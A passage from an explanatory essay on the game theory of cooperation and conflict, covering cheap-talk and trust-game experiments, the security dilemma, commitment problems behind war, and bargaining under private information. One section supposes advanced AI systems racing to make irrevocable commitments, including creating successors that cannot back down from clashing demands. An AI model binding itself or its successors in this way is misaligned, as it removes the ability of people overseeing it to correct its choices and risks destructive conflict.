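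Clark and colleagues tested a game of Aumann's type, with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0. Announcements raised the share of meetings in which both players took the risky action only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. Even after both had announced the risky action, players took it less than half the time, compared with more than 96 per cent in the game with the safe 800 points. Mismatched choices rose from 27 to 47 per cent of meetings, so some players lost points by believing the announcements.

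Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found nearly the opposite in games of the same type. When one player in each pair sent a written message, both took the risky action in 86 per cent of meetings, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without messages. Honesty alone doesn't explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure, 79 per cent of senders announced cooperation and only 12 per cent of those cooperated. Messages helped less when senders in a stag hunt had to choose their action before writing, much as Farrell had suggested.

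It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much. The confidence that players needed in their partners probably doesn't explain it, because Charness varied this from 67 per cent to 87.5 per cent, the level in Clark and colleagues' Aumann-type game, with little effect. Messages from one player aren't generally more effective than messages from both, either. In an earlier experiment that Charness reviews, where the safe option had a fixed value, two-way messages led to the efficient outcome in 90 per cent of cases and one-way messages in 53 per cent. Aumann was right that talk can become less effective when a speaker would gain by misleading the listener, but it doesn't always.

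### What the trust game measures

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs, but often one side must also worry that the other would rather exploit it. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced what became the standard experiment on this problem. A sender and an anonymous receiver start with $10 each. The sender can pass on any part of the $10, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns as much as they like. If the sender passes on everything, the pair has $40 to share instead of $20. But a receiver who wants only money returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing.

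According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), a short account of the experiment, 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and the average was $5.16. Berg and colleagues then showed new participants the earlier participants' choices. EconPort, an economics education site, reports that the new senders sent $5.36 on average and got $6.46 back.

The amount sent may not measure only trust, meaning the sender's belief that the receiver will reciprocate. Senders in the original experiment lost money on average, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later studies have found the same. Sending was therefore a poor investment on average, and some senders may simply like to give, as Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, pointed out. Receivers may likewise return money out of general generosity rather than reciprocity. To separate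 the two, Cox compared receivers whose senders had chosen to send money with receivers who got it automatically. When Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the test, the two groups did not differ significantly in what they returned.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 versions of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. People sent less when their partner was simulated, which fits the idea that part of the money is a gift. They also sent less when the experimenters paid only some participants, chosen at random. *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 versions, attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in amounts sent to differences in experimental procedure. Comparisons of trust between countries therefore mean little unless the experiments were run in the same way.

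### The security dilemma

States face a harsher version of this problem, because one state's precautions can threaten another. A state that arms out of fear gives its neighbour a reason to arm too, and each then sees its fear confirmed. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought such a spiral had helped cause the First World War, because each side had seen the other's arms purchases as hostile.

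The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled the problem as doubt about which game the states are playing. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs for a single state:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Benign state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
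| **Hostile state defects** | 2 | 0 |

Two benign states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching what the other does and both prefer mutual cooperation. A hostile state does best by defecting whatever the other does. Trust, written *t*, is the probability a state assigns to the other being benign. Suppose a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only it defects, −1 if only it cooperates, and 0 if both defect. If it expects other benign states to cooperate, its expected payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it cooperates only if *t* is at least 1/2.

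Fear on one side is enough to prevent cooperation that both want. Suppose everyone knows that state A is benign, but A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B is. A defects out of fear, and B foresees this and defects as well, even if it is benign. Since a hostile B would also have defected, A learns nothing about B's intentions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, prove more generally that peace requires each side's mistrust to be below a threshold. The threshold is lower, and peace harder to sustain, when there is more to gain from striking first or more to lose from being struck first.

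Acting in turn can help. Suppose A moves first and B can see what A does. A benign B will cooperate if A cooperates, but B will defect if A defects. With the payoffs above, A then needs a trust level of only 1/3 to cooperate, instead of 1/2. This advantage disappears if B is likely to misread A's move. If B mistakes cooperation for defection a third of the time, A again needs a trust level of 1/2.

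States sometimes misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought was consistent with the status quo but China considered a significant escalation. In their model of repeated encounters, two benign states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when a misreading has occurred. If only the state that misread the action knows what it saw, conflict can become permanent.

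### Why a costly gesture can reassure

A benign state can't overcome distrust by declaring its good intentions, because a hostile state would make the same declaration. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that it can earn trust with a gesture that carries a risk only a benign state would take. His main example was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions helped persuade the West that Soviet aims had changed.

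In Kydd's model, the states play the game twice, and the payoffs in the first round are α times those in the second. If benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, each state reveals its type. Two benign states will then cooperate in the second round, and all other pairs will defect.

A hostile state could pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first round. It would give up α in that round by not defecting, but would gain 2*t* on average in the second by exploiting the partners it had fooled. It therefore prefers to defect at once if α is at least 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates in the first round would also gain 2*t* on average in the second, but would give up only α(1 − 2*t*) in the first. It is therefore willing to cooperate if α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

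When trust is 1/3, both conditions hold if the stakes, α, are between 2/3 and 2. If the stakes are lower, hostile states cooperate too, so the gesture means little, and if they are higher, even benign states won't take the risk. Kydd showed that suitable stakes exist at any level of trust above zero, but the range narrows when trust is low. When trust is 1/10, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25, so a state that slightly misjudges the stakes will make a gesture that is either unconvincing or too dangerous.

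Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money with these payoffs. As predicted, benign players' share of the cooperative gestures was larger when first-round stakes were higher. It was under 60 per cent when those stakes were a fifth of the second round's and nearly 85 per cent when they were twice the second round's. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after intermediate stakes. Yet even then, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time when initial trust was 1/3. Low initial trust remained a serious obstacle, although Kydd had claimed that benign states could reassure each other however mistrustful they were at first.

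### Two firms in a dangerous race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar problem between two firms developing a dangerous technology. It opens with remarks in Davos in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would favour slowing AI development if their competitors slowed down too.

In the model, each firm's technology advances steadily until the firm chooses to stop, which is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built. When the risk is high enough relative to the gains from further progress, each firm wants to stop if the other does, as in a stag hunt.

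If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends by a definite point. Past that point, a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. Fudenberg and Koh then relax both assumptions. News of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. How the race ends depends on the level of trust:

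- With low trust, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that is too likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls as trust rises. Doubling the odds that the rival is rational cuts the limit to a quarter.

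In the numerical example, a disaster takes on average one unit of time to arrive while the race continues. If news of a stop takes on average two units to arrive, the low zone ends at about 9 per cent trust and the high zone begins at about 17 per cent. These thresholds are low because a lasting stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end. They aren't estimates for any real industry.

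Faster news makes stopping easier at every level of trust only when one firm stops first and the other follows. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn at about 8 per cent trust, using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and example. The figures are discounted future profits, as multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

| Average delay of news | 3.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never stop, against a rival that never stops** | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
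| **Stop first, with a rational rival following on the news** | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| **Stop at the same time as a rational rival** | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| **Let a rational rival stop, and follow on the news** | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

When news is slow, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now does best to stop too, since stopping yields 1.51 and waiting yields 1.45. If it waited for confirmation, it would keep racing, and risking disaster, long after the rival had stopped. When the delay falls to 1, waiting adds so little risk that it becomes the better choice. Both firms would then wait for the other to stop, so stopping simultaneously is no longer an equilibrium. Neither firm will stop first, because that yields 1.07 against 1.18 for racing. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a rational rival then follows soon enough. In this example, simultaneous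 stopping is no longer an equilibrium once the average delay is below about 2.3, and stopping in sequence becomes possible only below about 0.56. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster, although two rational firms would both have preferred to stop.

Even instant news doesn't make up for low trust. At 8 per cent trust, the model still allows up to a 30 per cent chance that two rational firms race until disaster strikes. The results also depend on firms being unable to start again once they stop. If they could, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could either keep rivals racing for longer or persuade them to stop sooner.

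## Why can agents not simply promise to cooperate?

Agents often distrust each other because they don't know what the other side wants. But a promise can also fail when they do know, because both can see that the promiser will later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem. A promise is credible to a rational listener only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

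### Reasoning back from the last move

The philosopher David Hume gave an example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Suppose Anil's field is ready this week and Bala's next week. A day's help leaves the helper worse off by 1 and the neighbour better off by 3. Anil asks for help now and promises to return it. But by next week his own crop will be in, and helping Bala would only leave him worse off by 1, so he will break his promise. Bala expects this and doesn't help, and each misses a gain of 2.

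Anil may be sincere when he makes the promise, because exchanging help is better for him than getting none. But his interests change once he has been helped. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when he makes it but not when he has to carry it out. Anil would therefore benefit from facing a penalty for breaking his word. If the penalty were greater than 1, he would return the help, so Bala would help first and Anil would never incur the penalty. A court that enforces contracts can provide such a penalty, and so can the prospect of many more harvests, if Bala would stop helping after a broken promise.

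### Investments that nobody makes

The same reasoning can stop people from investing. Suppose a parts maker can spend 6 on a machine that is useful to only one car firm and would earn the two companies 10 together. Once the parts maker has bought it, the 6 can't be recovered, and the car firm can renegotiate the price. If they split the 10 equally, the parts maker gets 5 and loses 1 overall. The car firm could promise in advance to pay 8, but both know that the parts maker would later accept 5 rather than nothing. So the parts maker doesn't buy the machine, and they forgo a joint gain of 4. In this situation, known as the hold-up problem, an investor goes ahead only if its own share of the return covers the cost.

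Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes a political version. A governing party pays for an investment, but whoever governs next decides who gets the proceeds. Suppose each term's budget is 1, the governing party keeps all of it, and spending 0.2 now would add 0.5 to the next budget. A party with an 80 per cent chance of staying in power expects 2.0 over the two terms if it invests and 1.8 if it doesn't, so it invests.

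Now suppose the investment would also strengthen the opposition and cut the party's chance of staying in power to 50 per cent. Investing would then yield the party only 1.55, which is 0.25 less than not investing, so it would choose not to invest. The opposition would have gained 0.55, more than enough to compensate the party, but it can't credibly promise to pay once it is in power. Powell cites a model in which the same problem leads rulers to keep their country poor, because productive investment would help their opponents to organise.

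### Fighting now for fear of a worse peace later

War raises the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth *p* − 0.1 to A and 0.9 − *p* to B. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave A anything between *p* − 0.1 and *p* + 0.1. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational states fail to agree on such a division. They have private information about their strength or resolve, which they have reason to misstate, and they may be unable to commit to a division even if they can find one.

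Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a state that expects to become weaker attacks while it is still strong. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state, A, would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner gets the prize in every remaining period. Fighting in the first period therefore gives A an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

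If there is peace today, A can receive at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so B will leave A at most 0.4.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| **War today** | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| **Peace, if B cannot bind itself** | at most 1.4 | at least 0.6 |
| **A deal that binds B** | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A fights, although both would prefer the deal in the last row, which would give A all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. A knows that tomorrow B could get 0.6 by going to war, but only 0.4 by keeping to the deal.

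Fearon stresses that the declining state, A, fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not an attack by B. Both states judge each other's motives and strength correctly. B need not be unusually greedy either, because any state that cared about its share would use its greater strength to demand more.

In this example, B could prevent the war by paying A more today. If B could borrow 0.15 from a third country and give it to A, A would get up to 1.55 from peace, and B would still be better off than if they fought. B could also give up some of its future strength. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B would have to leave A up to 0.6 tomorrow, which would make the division of 1.6 and 0.4 possible without any promise. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice in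 the same way.

A longer future can make cooperation harder here, although it makes cooperation easier in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In Fearon's version of the model with no final period, the declining state is more likely to attack the more it cares about the future, because it has more to lose from its later weakness. Laboratory experiments with real money have found the same effect.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if it never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, against the interests of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep such a promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so the fear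 of decline probably just made them more willing to risk war.

### First strikes and strategic territory

Fearon describes two other situations in which states can't commit to peace. In one, attacking first gives a large advantage. He compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repetition doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate in the next round.

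Suppose either state would win a prize worth 1 with probability 0.65 if it struck first, and war again lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack and will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. No division of the prize can satisfy both, because they would need 1.1 in total. Yet each would prefer half of the prize to a war in which both were equally likely to strike first, because that war would be worth only 0.4 to each.

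Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage leaves fewer divisions that both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles more likely to prevent agreement. He distinguishes this problem from a stag hunt, in which each state would attack only if it expected the other to. He thought two states could easily solve a stag hunt by talking, which looks optimistic because experiments on talk have had mixed results.

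In the other situation, the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. A state might accept losing a border area but fear that its rival would use the new position to demand more. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to pressure them further, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

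This problem arises only when the smallest possible concession, such as a mountain pass, sharply changes the military balance. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger state can take a little at a time and never ask for enough to make its rival fight.

### One condition behind all three

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Fearon's three cases are versions of the same problem. A deal that must hold over time breaks down if the amount one side could win by force is about to grow by more than the total that peace would save. In the two-period example, B can get 0.3 by fighting today and 0.6 by fighting tomorrow, an increase of 0.3. Peace saves only the 0.2 that the two states would together lose by fighting. In the first-strike example, a state that holds back lets its rival attack first, which lowers its own chance of winning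 from 0.65 to 0.35. This is again a shift of 0.3, against a saving of 0.2. When the territory is strategic, conceding it causes the shift.

The same condition applies within countries. In one model that Powell discusses, a rich elite can stage a coup only in hard times. The poor, who are in power, would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes. But the elite knows that the poor will raise taxes again once times improve and the threat has passed, so it takes power while it can.

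Powell also uses commitment problems to explain why some wars last so long. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and he doubts that private information can explain this, because each side usually knows the other's strength and tactics well after a few years of fighting.

This condition is hard to meet, however. If war destroys a fifth of everything in dispute, a state's chance of winning has to drop by at least 25 percentage points before patient states are sure to fight. Powell concedes that such large, rapid shifts may seem implausible, partly because a state in decline can spend more on weapons. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where a party can lose most of its power by losing a few seats. When Democrats expected to lose control soon, they were more likely to pass laws that made policies harder to change. Powell notes that we can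 learn little from such findings about places with weak institutions, where it is less clear what would make power shift so quickly.

### Testing commitment in the laboratory

The causes of real wars are hard to isolate because rival states always have some private information and can rarely bind themselves to keep their promises. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports experiments in which the political scientist Kai Quek varied these two factors separately. Players bargained as power shifted between them, and they could fight instead of agreeing. They fought much more often when they couldn't commit to an agreement, but private information made no significant difference. Because power was shifting in these games, private information may still cause conflict when power is stable.

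In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) also tested several ways of making agreements hold. Conflict became less common when enforcement came from outside, when the players created it themselves, and when it arose as a side effect. Quek found support for all three kinds of enforcement in the history of East Asian wars.

People sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. The economist Roman Sheremeta and his coauthors gave groups a non-binding procedure for settling conflicts, and many participants respected the outcome. When joining the procedure cost something, the groups that joined kept to the result much more often, but there was more conflict overall than when joining was free. Some people are therefore more trustworthy than the theory implies, but a negotiator who can't tell which people they are can make little use of this.

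### When the power to commit does harm

A reliable way to bind themselves would let agents make promises that others can trust, but it would also make their threats credible. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish someone's letters. Once the victim has refused to pay, publishing brings the blackmailer nothing and may lead to arrest, so a victim who understands this has reason to refuse. But if the blackmailer can arrange for the letters to go out automatically unless the money arrives, the victim may do better to pay.

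Even the power to make honest promises can help extortionists. If hackers lock files worth 10 to their owner and demand 4, the owner should pay only if the chance of getting the files back is more than 40 per cent. Hackers who could guarantee to return the files would get paid more often and could demand almost 10.

Commitment can also make chicken more dangerous. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver who visibly locks the steering wheel gets 1.5, because the other driver then has to swerve and gets 0.5. Suppose both can lock their wheels at the start, but each must decide before seeing whether the other has done so. If both lock, they crash and get 0. If neither does, they play ordinary chicken, in which each can expect 0.75 if both choose at random. A driver then does better by locking the wheel if they think the other is less than 60 per cent likely to do so. In the equilibrium where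 both drivers behave alike, each locks the wheel 60 per cent of the time. Compared with ordinary chicken, crashes rise from 25 to 40 per cent of meetings, and each driver's average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that advanced AI systems could get caught in this kind of race. He was concerned about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a rival's commitment even if the rival made it purely to exploit that tendency. Its rivals therefore have reason to commit early, and so does the agent itself, perhaps before it has thought carefully.

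The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AI systems each create a successor that must demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each learns of the other's move only after making its own. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down. Each system could try to avoid this by committing to demand 60 per cent unless the other has done the same, but a rival that knew about this exception could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer a commitment without one.

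More capable systems may be able to solve this problem. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could do so. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

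A commitment can also be a mistake, or become one when circumstances change. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. A system like this deters an enemy best if nobody can stop it, but that also makes a false alarm impossible to correct. Leaving a person in charge doesn't always prevent such errors. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an American missile defence system wrongly classified a British aircraft as a threat. Its operators had a minute to overrule it but trusted the classification, and both people on board died.

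### Limit commitments or build better ones?

Some proposals would restrict what machines can commit to. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced legislation to require human oversight of decisions about using nuclear weapons. But a human veto makes a threat less believable, so a government that wants the strongest possible deterrent has a reason to remove the veto. Another proposal would require a waiting period before any commitment became binding, so that each party could see what the others had announced and withdraw. This could prevent some clashes, but it could also start a new race to confirm first. A party known to withdraw when demands clash also encourages its rivals to demand more, as with the conditional 60 per cent demand.

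The Center on Long-Term Risk would rather develop commitments that help agents cooperate, including promises to cooperate only with agents that have made the same promise. Agents may need to inspect each other's code to make such promises work. The Center is especially interested in what it calls safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AI systems might keep their original demands but agree that, if these clash, neither will use its most destructive weapon. Neither has to accept a smaller share, and they don't have to agree about what is fair. The Center worries that AI systems or their developers could rule out such arrangements by mistake, and that efforts to prevent this could delay useful commitments.

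The Center also acknowledges that its approach may lead agents to make higher demands if they expect a clash to be less harmful. Others would then have reason to refuse the arrangement unless they could be sure it hadn't raised the demands. The Center regards what assurance they would need as an open question.

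## How does private information make agreement break down?

Even if a court could enforce every promise, private information could make two parties miss a deal that both want. Each knows something the other doesn't, such as the lowest price it would accept or how much a fight would hurt it. They could often find a deal by sharing what they know, but each may get better terms by misstating the facts, and each may fear that the other will use the truth against it.

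### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide and can fight if they don't agree. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so each would gain $30 on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, which is $40 wide because fighting would cost the two players $40 in total. As with the rival states in the previous section, the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal both sides prefer.

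This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. Nobody can divide a throne, and a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon doubts that such cases explain many wars, because states can usually include money or concessions on other issues in a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to avoid fighting over construction contracts.

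Overconfidence can also eliminate the range. If each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength. On the standard definition of rationality, however, two rational players with the same information would estimate the same odds. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and each should realise that its own estimate is incomplete. Both would gain by pooling their information, so a lack of information can't explain a war between rational states unless something also stops them from sharing what they know.

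### A gamble on the other side's weakness

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the exact figure. A demands a share *x* of the prize, and B must accept or fight.

B gets 1 − *x* by accepting and 0.5 minus its cost by fighting, so it fights if its cost is below *x* − 0.5. The probability of war is therefore (*x* − 0.5)/0.4 for demands between 0.5 and 0.9. A gets 0.4 on average from a war and *x* from peace.

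| A's demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0% | 0.500 |
| **0.55** | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| **0.60** | 25% | 0.550 |
| **0.65** | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| **0.70** | 50% | 0.550 |
| **0.80** | 75% | 0.500 |

A does best by demanding 0.65. If it asked for 0.01 more, it would gain 0.01 in the 62.5 per cent of cases where B accepts, but war would become 2.5 percentage points more likely, and each extra war would leave A with 0.4 instead of 0.65. The expected gain and loss are both 0.00625, so A has no reason to change its demand.

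War therefore breaks out 37.5 per cent of the time, although both sides are rational, agree about the odds and know that an even split would prevent it. A takes the risk because B will probably give in. A would make the safe demand only if war cost it at least 0.4. Fearon proved that under broad conditions, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's costs of fighting are low enough.

### Why B cannot just state its cost

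There would be no war if A knew B's cost, but B can't inform A just by announcing it. If A believed B's announcements, it would demand as much as B was willing to give up to avoid a war. A truthful B with a cost of 0.3 would be left with 0.2, but it would get 0.5 by claiming that war would cost it nothing. Every B would make that claim, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that free announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war in this model, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. Talk can do more in a stag hunt because both hunters want to catch the stag, whereas B wants A to demand less whatever B's true cost is.

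Even if B could prove its cost of war, it would have no reason to do so. A would then demand 0.5 plus that cost, or 0.7 on average, leaving B with 0.3, whereas B gets 0.38 on average by keeping its cost secret. B would have a reason to reveal its cost only if A promised it part of the savings from avoiding war.

Fearon finds the same difficulty in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military measures against Serbia. This had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria's plans, so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor, and pretended to go along with British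 proposals for a peace conference. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

### What makes a signal believable

A can learn something from a signal only if a B that fears war would not want to send it. Making the signal expensive doesn't always deter that B. Suppose A would lower its demand from 0.65 to 0.5 after seeing the signal. A B with a war cost of 0.3 would otherwise have accepted 0.35, so it gains 0.15. A B with a war cost of 0.05 would otherwise have fought for an expected 0.45, so it gains only 0.05. If the signal had the same price for both, the B that fears war more would be willing to pay more for it.

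Now suppose B signals by mobilising troops, which has a 60 per cent chance of setting off a war. The fearful B would lose 0.18 on average by doing this, more than it would gain, but the other B would lose only 0.03. Mobilising is therefore a credible sign of resolve, but it makes war more likely than not. With these numbers, a risk below 50 per cent wouldn't deter the fearful B from bluffing.

States send signals by mobilising, signing alliance treaties, stationing troops abroad or making public threats that leaders would be embarrassed to withdraw. Fearon concludes that such signals generally leave some risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it. War can also be a signal. He suggests that Finland may have fought the Soviet Union, and the Chechens may have fought Russia, partly to get a reputation for being hard to subdue.

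### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In the ultimatum example, different rules could prevent war. If an outsider imposed an even split, no B would want to fight, though A would object because it expects 0.556 from its ultimatum. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in some situations no procedure can always save the gains from agreement.

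They considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Trade is efficient if the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this under the following conditions:

- **The values are independent.** The seller's own value tells her nothing about the buyer's, and the reverse.
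- **The ranges of possible values overlap.** It is therefore uncertain beforehand whether a trade would be worthwhile. If the object were always worth less than 0.4 to the seller and more than 0.6 to the buyer, they could always trade at 0.5.
- **Every value within each range is possible.** If the seller's value could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would produce every worthwhile trade and no others.
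- **Taking part is voluntary.** Each side knows its own value when it decides whether to take part, and it stays out if it expects to lose.
- **Nobody else contributes money.** The seller receives only what the buyer pays.
- **Both maximise their average gain in money.** They don't mind risk, and their wealth doesn't affect how much they would pay for the object.

The theorem applies to any bargaining procedure, from sealed bids to weeks of haggling, because of a result called the revelation principle. If both sides are using their best strategies in a procedure, a go-between could instead ask each side privately for its value and make the moves that side would have made. Neither side would gain by lying, because the go-between would then play a strategy that is no better for that side. So if no go-between can both get honest reports and arrange every worthwhile trade, no other procedure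 can arrange them all either.

### How much the traders lose

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6 per meeting, counting meetings without a trade as zero. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows why this is too little to give both sides a reason to report their values honestly.

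A buyer with value *v* should trade with every seller whose value is lower, which happens with probability *v*. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount *d* could claim to have value *v*. This buyer would then trade as often and pay the same as an honest buyer with value *v*, but would gain *d* more from each trade, and so earn *dv* more on average. To prevent this lie, the procedure must let the buyer with the higher value earn at least that much more by being honest. Adding up these steps from zero, a buyer with value *v* must earn at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same calculation gives 1/6 for sellers. Buyers and sellers must therefore earn at least 1/3 in total for all of them to be honest, but the trades produce only 1/6.

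Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best possible procedure arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, gives the average gain as 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the 1/6 that would be gained if every beneficial trade took place. Buyer and seller can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher.

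In the equilibrium that achieves it, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and they lose a possible gain of 0.2. Trade fails in about 44 per cent of meetings where it would be worthwhile, but only about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

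The loss can be larger when values are distributed differently. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that if the values are independent, the best procedure always achieves at least half of the full gains. They also constructed cases in which it achieves barely more than half, so no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier results had only placed the highest possible guarantee between about 32 and 74 per cent.

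### What weakens the theorem

The problem is worst with one buyer and one seller. According to the textbook chapter, the loss per person approaches zero as the number of traders grows. In a large market, a buyer who pretends to value something less has little effect on its price and may miss a good purchase. But many negotiations can't include more traders. Two neighbouring states, for example, or a firm and its only supplier, have nobody else to bargain with.

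Correlated information also helps. If both values depend on something like the price of oil, each side's report helps predict what the other's should be. A procedure can therefore reward reports that fit together and penalise those that don't. Schottmüller notes that this can induce honest reports at no extra cost and make trade fully efficient.

An outside subsidy can work too, but in the example with values from 0 to 1 it would have to be at least 1/6 per meeting, which equals the average gain per meeting if every beneficial trade took place. A broker seeking a profit makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that a broker who controlled all trade between the two would profit most by allowing it only when the buyer's value was at least 1/2 higher than the seller's.

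Schottmüller cites a proof that efficient trade is also possible if the two parties start out owning fairly equal shares of the object. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that wealth doesn't affect what people would pay for the object. They found that efficient trade is then possible if people's preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

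### When the truth helps an opponent

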